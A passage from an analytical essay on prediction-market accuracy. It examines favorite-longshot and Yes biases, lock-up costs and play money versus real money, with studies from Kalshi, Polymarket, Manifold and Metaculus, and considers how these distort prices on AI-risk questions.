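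The winnings matter because Manifold uses the same currency for joke questions and serious ones. As described earlier, when traders have logarithmic utility, the price is an average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Suppose ten people with 1,000 mana each put the chance of an AI disaster at 10%, and an eleventh, also with 1,000 mana, puts it at 50%. The price is about 14%. If the eleventh trader then wins 10,000 mana on a joke question, the price rises to 31%, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

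In theory, bad forecasters lose their extra mana again. According to one regular user, the biggest winner from Whales vs Minnows lost it all on other questions. The second-biggest winner was already one of the best forecasters on the site, so the game gave more weight to someone who deserved it. Manifold later made questions like Whales vs Minnows harder to find and stopped counting their profits on its leaderboard of top traders.

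This correction is slow on long-dated AI questions. A trader who wins mana on a joke and bets it on a question about 2045 may hold that position for twenty years before the outcome costs them anything. Until then, the bet keeps affecting the price unless other traders tie up enough of their own mana to offset it.

### What Kalshi bettors lose

Losses on Kalshi are in dollars, so betting for fun costs more there and correcting a price pays better. Jonathan Becker made the largest comparison across subjects in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, using 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025, worth $18.26 billion. Takers, who accept other users' offers, came close to breaking even in finance, lost more in sports, and lost still more in entertainment. One would expect this order if people pay to bet on subjects they enjoy.

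However, takers can lose money even if the price is right. In the inflation example at the start, "yes" cost 32 cents and "no" cost 72 cents, so someone who bought both would pay $1.04 for a certain $1. This gap between offers accounts for part of takers' losses, and it tends to be narrower where many professionals compete. Prices in finance are also easier to check. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) notes that futures markets and professional economists already forecast interest rates, so a Kalshi trader can compare a price with those forecasts. Someone betting on a film award usually has less information. Becker's comparison is therefore consistent with betting for fun, but it can't separate the effect of fun from the effect of lacking good information.

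Asterisk also tested whether heavier trading goes with better forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket. It found this relationship in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. Asterisk suggests that the busiest short markets may be on entertaining topics that attract less informed traders, or that a few people may account for most of the money. It did not test either explanation.

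Casual bettors may improve some prices. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly resolved "no". Their losses help pay market makers, who keep offers open to both buyers and sellers, for the risk of trading with people who have inside knowledge. That risk was greater in markets on a single company or person, but the gap between buy and sell offers was only modestly wider there than in broader markets. Without the casual money, market makers would probably have to charge more, and well-informed traders would have less reason to take part.

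### Which AI questions people trade

Entertainment can also influence which questions get markets. In January 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten pointed to a $686,000 Polymarket question on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week. He listed questions that matter more to public debate, including whether the AI bubble will burst, whether scaling up current methods will lead to human-level AI, and whether AI will be misaligned (have goals that conflict with what people want). He acknowledged that some of the questions on his list are hard to resolve or won't be answered for a long time, so a lack of entertainment value isn't the only reason exchanges neglect them.

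The AI questions that exchanges offer often have little practical use. Asterisk counted a few dozen AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million in total trading, compared with $3.8 billion traded in markets on wars, bank failures and similar risks. The AI markets mostly asked which company would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version uses rankings from Arena, a site where people vote for the AI answers they prefer. Asterisk argues that a week is too short to matter to a company choosing a supplier, and that experts don't consider Arena's votes a credible measure of quality. The article's author now runs an AI forecasting company that competes with prediction markets.

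Alexander's own Manifold questions have the same writer and target year, which makes their trader counts easier to compare. The film question has 4,463 traders, according to Accrue. A question on whether AI will cause a visible break in American economic trends has 618, and one on whether the big technology companies will be ahead of specialist AI companies has 145. An investor or a government would probably learn more from these last two. Amusement can't explain the whole ranking, though, because a question on romantic relationships with AI has 521 traders, fewer than the one on the economy.

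More traders don't necessarily make a question more informative. Under the rules on Manifold's page for the film question, the film must be roughly comparable to a big studio production, but need only be "pretty good". The price therefore reflects both traders' forecasts of the technology and their guesses about how generous the judge will be.

The most active of Kendiukhov's Manifold questions in *AI Doom Markets* is about how AI would kill everyone, if it did. When the post appeared, the leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources, and an engineered pandemic was second. Kendiukhov called another of the questions "rather non-serious". A commenter described many of them as "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's play money), because nobody could collect the winnings.

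Subjects that are fun to argue about also attract many traders when there are winnings to collect. Manifold's *Who will endorse Yudkowsky and Soares' book?* concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of AI. It attracted 182 traders and 57,000 mana in volume. Another Manifold market, *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*, asked what a survey of AI researchers would find. It attracted only 14 traders and 533 mana.

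A commenter on the survey question blamed its payoff. Shares paid in proportion to the survey's answer, which could realistically range only from about 5% to 35%. At a price of 20%, someone who correctly expected 25% could spend 100 mana and make a profit of 25, while someone who correctly expected 15% would make about 6. If the question had instead asked whether the answer would be above 20%, at even odds, either of them could have doubled their money. The commenter recommended this format as "more exciting", and it would also have paid traders more for the same knowledge.

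The survey question did attract some research. One user posted the results of an informal poll from an AI safety channel at a 2023 conference, where 58 people put the risk at about 32% on average. The user said this was probably too high, because people who work on safety are unusually worried and the lowest option covered everything from 0% to 20%. That comment would have told a reader more than the price, which was set by 14 people.

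## Why are unlikely outcomes often priced too high?

Prices on unlikely events tend to be too high even when nobody is joking or supporting a side. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes (longshots) cost more than they are worth and likely outcomes (favorites) cost less. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, trace the pattern to a 1949 study of horse-race bettors. Researchers have since found it at racetracks around the world, with a few exceptions in Hong Kong and Japan. On a prediction market with this bias, events priced at 5% happen less than 5% of the time, and events priced at 95% happen more than 95%.

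Economists have several explanations for why unlikely outcomes are often priced too high, and none of them requires signalling. A low price on an AI disaster could therefore be too high even if no trader cared about showing concern.

### A taste for risk or misjudged chances

Snowberg and Wolfers studied all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer, where a winning $1 bet earns at least $100, lost 61% of the money staked. Bets placed at random lost 23%, and bets on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%.

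One explanation is that bettors know the chances but enjoy risk, so they accept a worse average return for the possibility of a large win. Another is that they misjudge the chances. Laboratory studies have found that people are bad at telling small probabilities from tiny ones and so pay similar amounts for bets on either.

Bets on which horse will win can't show whether bettors like risk or misjudge the horses' chances, because some degree of either could explain any pattern of losses. Snowberg and Wolfers show that theories in which bettors enjoy bragging rights after a win at long odds, or the thrill of holding a longshot ticket, make the same predictions as a taste for risk, so these bets can't distinguish them from misjudgement either.

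The researchers used more complicated bets to tell the explanations apart. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. Suppose horse A is at 4/1 and horse B is at 9/1. If we ignore the track's cut, bettors are treating A's chance of winning as 1 in 5 and B's as 1 in 10. If A wins, B's chance of beating the rest is 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 12.5%. Someone who judges each step separately puts the chance of A first and B second at 0.2 × 0.125, or 1 in 40, which corresponds to odds of 39/1. A bettor who loves risk would accept shorter odds, because the exacta is much riskier than a bet on either horse alone. The actual average odds on exactas like this one were 39/1.

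The misjudgement model came closer to the actual price than the other model for 58% of 197,551 exactas and for 71% of bets on the first three horses in order. Neither model explained prices well for horses at long odds, the range that matters most for questions about disasters.

The result is evidence against bragging rights as an explanation for the racetrack bias, at least where the pleasure of bragging depends on the size of the payout. The pleasure of backing one's own community may instead depend on what the bet is about, and a race between unfamiliar horses offers little of that pleasure. The racetrack evidence shows that a large bias can arise without group loyalty, but it can't show whether loyalty adds to the bias elsewhere.

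### Disagreement among traders

Disagreement among traders can also push the price of an unlikely outcome too high. In Manski's model, described earlier, each trader spends their entire budget on whichever side looks underpriced. Suppose traders' estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 20%, and their average of 10% is correct. The price settles at about 17%. At that price, one-sixth of the traders think "yes" is underpriced and five-sixths think "no" is. But "no" shares cost five times as much, so the two groups buy equal numbers of shares.

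The sceptics in this example are more numerous and closer to the truth, yet they can't bring the price down to 10%. This result depends on how traders choose their stakes. If the same traders had logarithmic utility, they would bet more the further the price was from their beliefs, and the price would be 10%.

### Evidence from Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues tested for the bias on Kalshi, using trades from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They kept 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, leaving out any with less than $1,000 in trading or open for less than 24 hours. For each contract, they recorded the last price on the closing day and, where possible, on each of the ten days before. Counting both the "yes" and "no" sides gave them 313,972 prices. About two-thirds of these were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more.

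Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate closer to closing. But buyers lost over 60% of the money they spent on contracts costing 10 cents or less, after fees, while those who bought contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. The average return across all contracts was about −20%.

That average gives every contract equal weight, however much money traders put into it, so it does not mean that traders as a group lost a fifth of their money. Suppose "yes" costs 5 cents on an event with a 3% chance. The buyer of "yes" loses 2 cents on average, or 40% of the stake. The buyer of "no" pays 95 cents and gains 2 cents on average, or about 2%. The average of the two returns is −19%, although the two traders together lose nothing.

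Becker also studied Kalshi but found a much smaller error. Contracts trading at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, so buyers lost about 16% on average. One likely reason for the difference is that Bürgi and colleagues' cheapest group includes contracts at 1 or 2 cents, where a small error is a large share of the price. Another is that Becker's data include most of the sports trading that Kalshi added in 2025.

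Thin trading doesn't seem to be the cause. Bürgi and colleagues split the contracts into five groups by trading volume and found the bias in every group. They found the same when they split the contracts by average trade size. The bias also appeared in every year, though it was weaker in 2025.

Makers, who post the offers, lost 9.6% on average, while takers lost 31.5%. Makers did better partly because they get better prices and, at the time, paid no fees. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%, but those who bought cheap contracts still lost money.

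Bürgi and colleagues used the makers' losses to help choose between explanations. In their model, traders hold different beliefs and each buys one contract. Traders with extreme views (takers) accept existing offers, while more moderate traders (makers) post offers and wait for a match. If beliefs were right on average, makers could profit from the takers' extreme views, and would profit most on cheap contracts. Makers instead lost money, and lost the most on cheap contracts, so disagreement alone can't explain their losses.

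The model fits once the average belief is slightly too close to 50%:

average belief = true chance + *β*(0.5 − true chance)

The best fits had *β* between 0.06 and 0.12. At the paper's preferred value of 0.09, traders would on average put the chance of a 2% event at about 6% and that of an impossible event at 4.5%. The model also requires only moderate disagreement, with individual beliefs typically about 11 percentage points from the average.

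Bürgi and colleagues interpret *β* as a tendency to overestimate small probabilities. But they estimated it from returns and did not ask traders what they believed. If some people knowingly overpaid for longshots because they enjoyed betting on them, the model would also classify this as overestimation.

Profit-seekers may have left the bias in place because exploiting it was not very attractive. Makers earned an average return of 2.6% on expensive contracts, but individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33%. Half of the contracts attracted less than $9,000 in total stakes. Bürgi and colleagues add that traders may not have known about the pattern, in which case publishing it could weaken it.

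The bias isn't inevitable. Berg and Rietz (2019), whom Bürgi and colleagues cite, found none in the Iowa Electronic Markets, the academic exchange that grew out of the 1988 election market. Iowa capped stakes, charged no fees, and is best known for elections, so several differences could explain the contrast. The Princeton thesis *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026) examined 188,509 resolved Polymarket markets and found the bias in every subject. It was mild overall, with a slope of 1.112, where 1 would mean no bias.

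### How the bias varies by subject and time

A reader who wants to correct a price needs to know how large the bias is for that kind of question. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured this using 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Le estimated a slope *b* for each combination of subject, time left and trade size. Leaving aside any general tilt towards "yes" or "no", the corrected probability at price *p* is

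*p*ᵇ ÷ (*p*ᵇ + (1 − *p*)ᵇ)

A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, as with the favorite-longshot bias. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. Applying the formula to a price of 10% on Kalshi, more than a month before closing, gives very different results by subject:

| Subject | Slope | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.74 | 2% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 2% |
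| Weather | 1.37 | 5% |
| Crypto | 1.36 | 5% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 7% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 11% |

Prices also tend to be closer to 50% than they should be when a market is far from closing. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before closing. Sports prices are nearly correct in the final two days but far too close to 50% long before closing. Weather prices are too extreme in the last hour, when outcomes priced at 10% happen about 18% of the time. Le suggests that traders overreact to the latest forecast.

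Le's subjects don't include AI, so the table doesn't show whether a 10% price on an AI question should be nearer 2% or 11%. The estimates also leave out prices below 5 cents, where many disaster questions trade. Le calculates that roughly half of the variation in slopes is statistical noise.

Politics is the closest match to a subject with rival camps, and its prices showed the most persistent compression on both exchanges. Le attributes this to convinced traders on each side, who keep the price away from the extremes. On Kalshi, the slope was 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts but 1.19 for single contracts, so larger trades were made at more compressed prices. The difference between large and small trades was not reliable on Polymarket. Bürgi and colleagues, who gave large and small contracts equal weight and looked only at the last ten days, found a weaker and statistically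 uncertain bias in politics.

As on Intrade, the trades alone don't show whether partisan loyalty or honest disagreement was responsible.

### Overpaying for "yes"

Some markets that seem to have a favorite-longshot bias have a Yes bias instead, in which traders overpay for "yes" whatever its probability. The two biases look alike at low prices but differ at high ones. If traders always pay 2 cents too much for "yes", events priced at 5% will happen 3% of the time, as they might under a favorite-longshot bias. But events priced at 95% will happen only 93% of the time, whereas under a favorite-longshot bias they would happen more than 95% of the time.

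Cheap "no" shares are longshots too, so a favorite-longshot bias alone would make them a bad purchase. But Becker found that buying "no" at 1 cent gained 23% on average, while buying "yes" at 1 cent lost 41%. At that price, the preference for "yes" was clearly stronger than any general taste for longshots.

Bürgi and colleagues' results suggest that the reason depends on the type of question. They fitted a straight line to the profit on "yes" contracts at each price. Over the whole sample, the line implies a loss of about 1.6 cents at a price of 5 cents and a gain of about 1.5 cents at 95 cents, which is close to a pure favorite-longshot bias. For events where only one of several outcomes can win, such as an Oscar, the loss at 5 cents is about 1.7 cents, but there is no gain at 95 cents, which is closer to a Yes bias. Questions about which company will have the best AI model also allow only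 one winner.

Bartlett and O'Hara found a Yes bias in Kalshi markets on a single company or person. "Yes" contracts were too expensive at all prices, including those in the middle of the range, where a favorite-longshot bias should be small. Makers, who often took the other side, earned 1.91 cents per contract in these markets, compared with 0.82 cents in markets on broad economic and financial measures.

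The clearest examples are "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will say a particular word. The Cryptonomist (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of more than 35,000 such markets on Kalshi, in which "Yes" bets priced at around 50% paid out only about 40% of the time. Quantpedia's *How Wise is the Crowd in Prediction Markets* summarises research by Deleep, Lee and colleagues, who initially saw an apparent favorite-longshot bias in mention markets. After they adjusted for how far each contract was through its life, they identified the pattern as a Yes bias.

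Polymarket traders show a similar preference. Investment Officer reports that Reichenbach and Walther analysed more than 124 million trades there and found that traders tended to overtrade "yes" and the default option.

Deleep and colleagues also found that the richest traders lost money to smaller ones on average, and suggest that the rich traders were acting on ideological conviction. Trading records can't confirm this, because an overconfident rich trader would lose money in the same way.

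Yes bias matters for AI questions because their wording usually makes "yes" the dramatic answer. A question on whether AI will cause a disaster may be priced too high simply because people prefer to buy "yes". If the question asked whether the world would avoid the disaster, the same preference would make the disaster look less likely.

### The cost of waiting

In February 2022, Manifold gave a wrestler a 9% chance of becoming president. He had no political experience and had not announced that he was running. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten called the price "inexcusably wrong". He calculated that if he bet a new user's whole starting balance of 1,000 mana on "no" to correct the price, he would make about 35 mana in two and a half years.

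What he would give up by having his mana tied to the question is the lock-up cost. If "yes" costs *p*, a "no" share costs 1 − *p* and pays 1 if the event doesn't happen. A trader who is certain it won't happen therefore earns

return = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

over the whole wait, however long that is. At a price of 9%, the return is 9.9%, or about 3.8% a year for two and a half years. Alexander would have earned much less because his own purchase would have pushed the price from 9% down to 2%, making each "no" share more expensive than the last. His return would have been 3.5% in total, or about 1.4% a year.

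He would also have been relying on mana to keep its value, and the 2024 devaluation would have cost him far more than he gained.

The effect grows quickly with time. Consider a trader who is certain that an event won't happen but could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Over *T* years, buying "no" is worthwhile only if

*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ 1.05ᵀ

Betting against an event that seems impossible is worthwhile only if the price is above about 5% for a question that resolves in one year, 11% for two and a half years, 39% for ten years and 62% for twenty. The price of an AI question for 2036 could therefore stay at 10% even if every trader thought the event was impossible.

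Having money tied up until a question resolves deters buyers of "yes" too. Someone who gives an event in twenty years a 10% chance would pay less than 4 cents for a share that might pay $1, if they could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The wait therefore leaves errors uncorrected in both directions rather than raising prices by itself. But an event with a 2% chance can be overpriced by far more than it can be underpriced, because its price can't fall below zero. Questions on Manifold also commonly start at 50%, so traders have to push the price of an unlikely event down, and they have no financial reason to continue once the return no longer justifies the wait.

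Evidence from Intrade fits this account. Bürgi and colleagues report that Page and Clemen (2013) found longshots overpriced there, but only in trades made well over ten days before a contract closed. Near closing, prices matched how often events happened. Page and Clemen attributed the difference to traders valuing a distant payout less than an immediate one. This can't explain the Kalshi bias, because Bürgi and colleagues used only prices from the last ten days before closing.

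Traders can sometimes profit before the outcome is known. If the wrestler's price fell from 9% to 2% within a year, someone who had bought "no" at the start could sell at a profit of almost 8%. But other traders would have to push the price down, and they face the same lock-up cost.

Platforms can reduce the cost by lending traders the stake. Alexander suggested that Manifold offer each user an interest-free loan of 10 mana per question, usable only on that question. On the wrestler market, a 10-mana loan would have earned about 1 mana. He estimated that if all of Manifold's roughly 200 users at the time had taken one, the price would have fallen to about 1%. The platform would have to stop people from selling their shares and spending the loan elsewhere, and decide what to do about users who couldn't repay. Traders would still bear the risk of being wrong, so loans help most when traders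 are confident about the answer.

A minimum price can stop traders from fully correcting an overpriced outcome. Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, so a share in an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance costs at least ten times its expected payout. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, so they have no funds locked up until a question resolves. Alexander therefore expected Metaculus to give the wrestler a very low probability. When Manifold's price on a distant question is higher than the Metaculus forecast, part of the gap may exist because Manifold traders have to wait for their payout.

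### What should be left over for signalling?

Each explanation makes a different prediction about an AI question with a low price.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Taste for risk | Traders overpay by a similar amount for other bets with equally large payouts |
| Misjudged small chances | Equally unlikely events in other subjects are overpriced too |
| Disagreement | The error is larger when traders' estimates are more widely spread |
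| Yes bias | The error changes direction when "yes" means that the disaster doesn't happen |
| Lock-up cost | The error shrinks as the resolution date approaches, or when the platform offers loans |
| Signalling or loyalty | The AI price is too high even compared with a similar question that no group cares about |

Researchers could use these predictions to remove the other causes one at a time. Suppose one market gives a 12% chance that an AI system will cause at least 1,000 deaths by 2036, and another gives a 92% chance that no AI system will. The second price implies an 8% chance of the disaster. If Yes bias is equally strong in both markets, averaging 12% and 8% removes it, leaving 10%. A trader could profit by buying "no" in both markets for a total of 96 cents and collecting $1, but a 4% return over ten years would attract few people.

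The researchers would then need a comparison question with the same date, a similar chance of happening and a similar spread of opinion, but no community attached to it. A question about a large volcanic eruption might work, because geological records give a rough idea of how often one happens. If the chance estimated from those records is 2% and the market's estimate is 8% after the same averaging, 6 percentage points of error have arisen without anyone signalling a view about AI.

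The AI price is still 2 points higher than the eruption price. Signalling, betting for fun, or a real difference in risk could explain the gap. AI disasters have no equivalent of the geological record, so we can't tell from the prices alone which explanation is right.

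## Is play money less accurate than real money?

If AI disasters are overpriced on Manifold, one obvious possible cause is its use of play money. Traders there lose little by betting carelessly or out of loyalty to a group, and they gain little by correcting such bets. Researchers have tested whether this matters by comparing the accuracy of real-money and play-money markets on the same events. Some comparisons found no detectable difference and others found real-money markets more accurate, but a play-money site did better than the real-money exchanges on the 2022 US midterm elections. None of these comparisons focused on AI.

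### The football test

The best-known comparison, *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), covers 208 professional American football games over 14 weeks in 2003. People on TradeSports bet their own dollars, while people on NewsFutures played for free with the site's currency. Both sites sold contracts that paid 100 if a team won. The researchers recorded the last price before noon on the day of each game, without telling the traders. About 100 people traded each game on NewsFutures, and the average contract on TradeSports had $7,530 in trades.

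The two sites were almost equally accurate. Favourites on TradeSports had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of their games, while those on NewsFutures averaged 65.6 and won 66.8%. Both results convert to a Brier score of about 0.219, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

The researchers also entered both sets of prices in an online contest against 1,947 people, who gave their own probabilities for the same games. NewsFutures finished the 21-week season in sixth place and TradeSports in eighth. The average of the contestants' forecasts also did well, but not as well as the markets. After 14 weeks it ranked 39th, when the markets were 11th and 12th.

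Servan-Schreiber was the chief executive of NewsFutures and so had an interest in the result, but the prices and outcomes were public. A bigger problem is that football is a weak test for questions about AI. Bookmakers publish odds on every game, so NewsFutures users could start from prices already set by real-money betting. The researchers note that prices on the two sites differed by 3.4 points on average, so traders can't all have copied the same odds, but they may still have started from the odds and adjusted them. The result shows that play money can be as accurate as real money when real-money prices are available to copy, and many AI questions have no such prices.

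The paper notes that the press and fans study football teams closely and that forecasters have little reason to hide their opinions about a game. Traders also learn the result within hours. On a question about AI in 2045, traders have much less information, may want to support a community, and must wait decades to learn whether they were right.

Football also makes it hard for one market to score much better than another. Most games are fairly even, so the best forecasts score only slightly better than 0.25. With 208 games, luck alone typically moves a site's score by about 0.01. Few prices were close to 0% or 100%, so the study provides little evidence on whether a play-money price of 2% is reliable.

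### Films and other events

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on non-sports events. This fits the idea that play money works best where others have already done the research.

However, in *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*, Gruca, Berg and Cipriano found no significant difference in accuracy between box office forecasts based on real-money prices from the Iowa Electronic Markets and those based on play-money prices from the Hollywood Stock Exchange. They compared only nineteen films, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

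Comparing two websites also can't isolate the effect of currency, because the sites differ in their users, fees and rules. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) reduced this problem by studying iPredict, a single platform that offered both real-money and play-money contracts. Across all 44,169 trading observations, play money appeared slightly more accurate, though the difference could have been due to chance. Among contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. The two results probably differed because the play-money contracts covered easier events overall.

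The iPredict comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of money. Real money did better, but the comparison doesn't show why. People may think harder when they can lose their own money, or well-informed people may prefer markets where they can profit. Either would make the real-money price more useful.

### Does play money end up with the best forecasters?

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that each type of money has an advantage. Real money probably gives people a stronger reason to do research. But it gives more influence to the rich, who may have inherited their wealth or earned it through skills unrelated to forecasting. In principle, people can build up play money only by forecasting well, so the best forecasters should gain influence over time.

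A small example shows how this would work. Two traders with logarithmic utility have 1,000 mana each. One believes that a type of event happens 80% of the time, which is correct, and the other believes 50%. The price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, so it starts at 65%. When an event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by

belief ÷ price

so the better forecaster now has 1,231 mana and the other has 769. On the next question of the same type, the price is 68.5%, which is closer to the truth. Bad luck can reverse this for a while, but the better forecaster gains in the long run.

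The process works less well if the platform gives more currency to traders who lose. If it tops the second trader back up to 1,000 mana, the next price is only 66.6%, and more than half of the improvement disappears. NewsFutures gave extra currency to anyone whose balance fell below a certain level, but some of its best traders built up as much as 20,000 times the starting allowance, so the top-ups can't have mattered much to them. Manifold users can also get mana without forecasting well, so a large balance may belong to a good forecaster, a frequent visitor or someone who bought mana.

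Gruca and colleagues tested whether the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange became more accurate as wealth moved between traders, but found no significant improvement between 1999 and 2002. They suggest less knowledgeable people may have kept joining, although newcomers also made it easier for others to trade.

Questions about AI in 2045 take years to pay out, so most of the mana bet on them will have come from questions about something else. People who are good at forecasting AI that far ahead will have more mana to bet only if skill at short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

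### The case for play money in 2026

Servan-Schreiber (2026) restated the case for play money in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, after making a similar argument in a Bloomberg opinion article earlier in July 2026. Hypermind is Servan-Schreiber's play-money market. Its design avoids some of the problems above, because everyone starts with the same amount of play money and nobody gets a refill. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year in proportion to their profits.

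The report covers 1,141 Hypermind questions that resolved between May 2014 and July 2026. It compares their Brier scores with those of Polymarket and Kalshi questions of broad interest, using prices from halfway through each question's life. Because the platforms cover different subjects, the report also adjusts the Polymarket and Kalshi scores to match Hypermind's mix of topics.

| Platform | Currency | Questions | Brier score | With Hypermind's mix of topics |
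|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Play money with cash prizes | 1,141 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Polymarket | Real money | 259 | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| Kalshi | Real money | 183 | 0.199 | 0.151 |

Servan-Schreiber concludes only that Hypermind is probably in the same range as the other two. The platforms have listed very few identical questions, and questions on the same topic can differ in difficulty. An election between two evenly matched candidates is harder to forecast than one with a clear leader, but both count as politics.

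Hypermind also offers cash prizes and has paid out €72,000 over its history. Its users can win money but can't lose any. The results therefore support free-to-enter markets with cash prizes more than they support a site where the currency buys almost nothing.

### Why overall scores mislead

The difficulty of the questions affects a site's overall Brier score as much as the skill of its users. Suppose a site lists ten equally matched candidates for a job and asks a separate question about each. Someone who knows nothing can answer 10% to all ten and get a score of

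(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.09

On a single question between two equally matched candidates, the same ignorance scores 0.25.

Hypermind's score of 0.119 also comes from counting each candidate separately in this way, which could make Hypermind look more accurate than it is. The effect seems small, because Hypermind scores about 0.125 on questions with only two possible answers, averaged over their whole lives. Kalshi's mix of markets makes it look less accurate instead. Servan-Schreiber found that 88% of 347,373 Kalshi markets had a price between 45% and 50% at their midpoint, mostly because the exchange repeatedly lists short-term contracts that are close to even. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score nearly 0.25 on these.

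The developer wasabipesto, in *Calibration City*, describes being reluctant to publish overall Brier scores for this reason. A second site, Brier.fyi, instead groups equivalent questions from different platforms. When it launched with 931 linked markets, Kalshi was ahead by a few percent, but no platform led on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport, while Metaculus did best on science. Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen said he was "slightly peeved at how low Manifold currently ranks".

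Matching questions across platforms takes a lot of work, so good comparisons are scarce. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes a project that had found 43 comparable questions on Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, but was still removing errors from its data. In *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?*, a student planned in 2025 to compare at least 150 pairs of questions. An early chart of about 100 pairs showed a few Manifold prices that stayed wrong while Polymarket's moved, including one on how many SpaceX Starships would reach space. The student attributed this to a lack of attention on Manifold.

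### What elections add

Elections are useful for comparing platforms because many of them host the same questions. In *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, First Sigma compared forecasts of the 2022 US midterms. Metaculus came first, followed by the poll-based model of the website FiveThirtyEight. Manifold, then less than a year old, came third with a score close to the average, and the real-money exchanges Polymarket and PredictIt did worse.

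Real-money markets did better on the main question of 2024, the US presidential election. According to Scott Alexander's post *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, Polymarket and other real-money markets gave Donald Trump around a 60% chance before the election, while Manifold and Metaculus were near 50%. Trump won, which gives the real-money markets a Brier score of about 0.16 and the others about 0.25.

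The gap looks large, but one election is weak evidence. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that 50% or 60% was the right probability. After Trump's win, the chance that 60% was right is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) = 55%

The real-money markets were also not independent witnesses. Alexander thinks the smaller ones were probably following Polymarket, because traders could profit from any difference.

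*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared average daily Brier scores in seven battleground states during the last month of the campaign. Polymarket did better than Kalshi in all seven, averaging 0.167 against 0.182, and both generally did better than forecasts based on polls. But Trump won all seven states, so any forecaster who consistently gave him a higher chance would have scored better in every state, which makes the results closer to one test than to seven separate ones.

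Average daily scores have another flaw, according to *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025). A faulty model may jump towards one candidate for no good reason and then predictably fall back. If that candidate wins, the jump improves the model's average score. The same could happen to a market after a burst of partisan trading.

More money does not guarantee better forecasts either. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle. About 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. PredictIt had the least trading and had historically capped each trader's position at $850, while Polymarket had by far the most trading. However, each exchange chose which markets to list, so these percentages, like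 overall Brier scores, don't compare the exchanges on the same questions. In the seven states where Polymarket and Kalshi can be compared directly, Polymarket did better.

The most relevant result for small AI questions may come from Kalshi's markets on individual U.S. House races, which were offered for only six days and drew few traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* found that these markets were less accurate and attributed this to the weak incentive to trade when volume is low. A real-money market where nobody can earn much has some of the same problems as a play-money market.

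### Manifold against Metaculus

Manifold's prices are generally well calibrated. Rasooly and Rozzi reproduce a chart from November 2023 in which questions priced near 40% had resolved "yes" about 40% of the time. They describe Manifold's Brier scores as comparable to Metaculus's but slightly worse.

*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared the two sites on 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. It averaged each forecast's error over the period when the question was open on both sites. The average error was 0.084 on Metaculus and 0.107 on Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions. The difference was too consistent to be due to chance. It is about the same as the difference between giving 71% and 67% to an event that happens.

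The sample favoured Metaculus in some ways. All the questions came from Metaculus, and its version of each question usually had many more forecasters. The person who ran the bot picked questions by personal preference, mostly ones in the effective altruism category or about the war in Ukraine. The comparison's author also worked for Metaculus, but disclosed this and published the code.

Since Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, a shortage of money can't be the whole reason for Manifold's lower accuracy. Lack of attention is a better candidate. One commenter who had used Manifold thought that some of the copied questions had attracted fewer than ten trades and were obviously mispriced, but nobody had noticed. Metaculus has fewer and more carefully chosen questions, so its users are less likely to overlook one. The comparison's author noted that Manifold users could have profited by copying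 the Metaculus forecasts, which were free, but the few traders on some questions apparently didn't.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* offers further evidence that activity matters for accuracy. It measured how much better Manifold's prices were than a forecast based only on how often questions resolve "yes". The least useful prices came from questions that were open for 7 to 20 days and had no more than 175 mana in trades. The post recommends looking for questions open for at least 20 days with at least 350 mana in volume, an amount small enough for one new user to trade alone. Questions open for a short time were hard to predict even with heavy trading, so some of the difference comes from the questions themselves.

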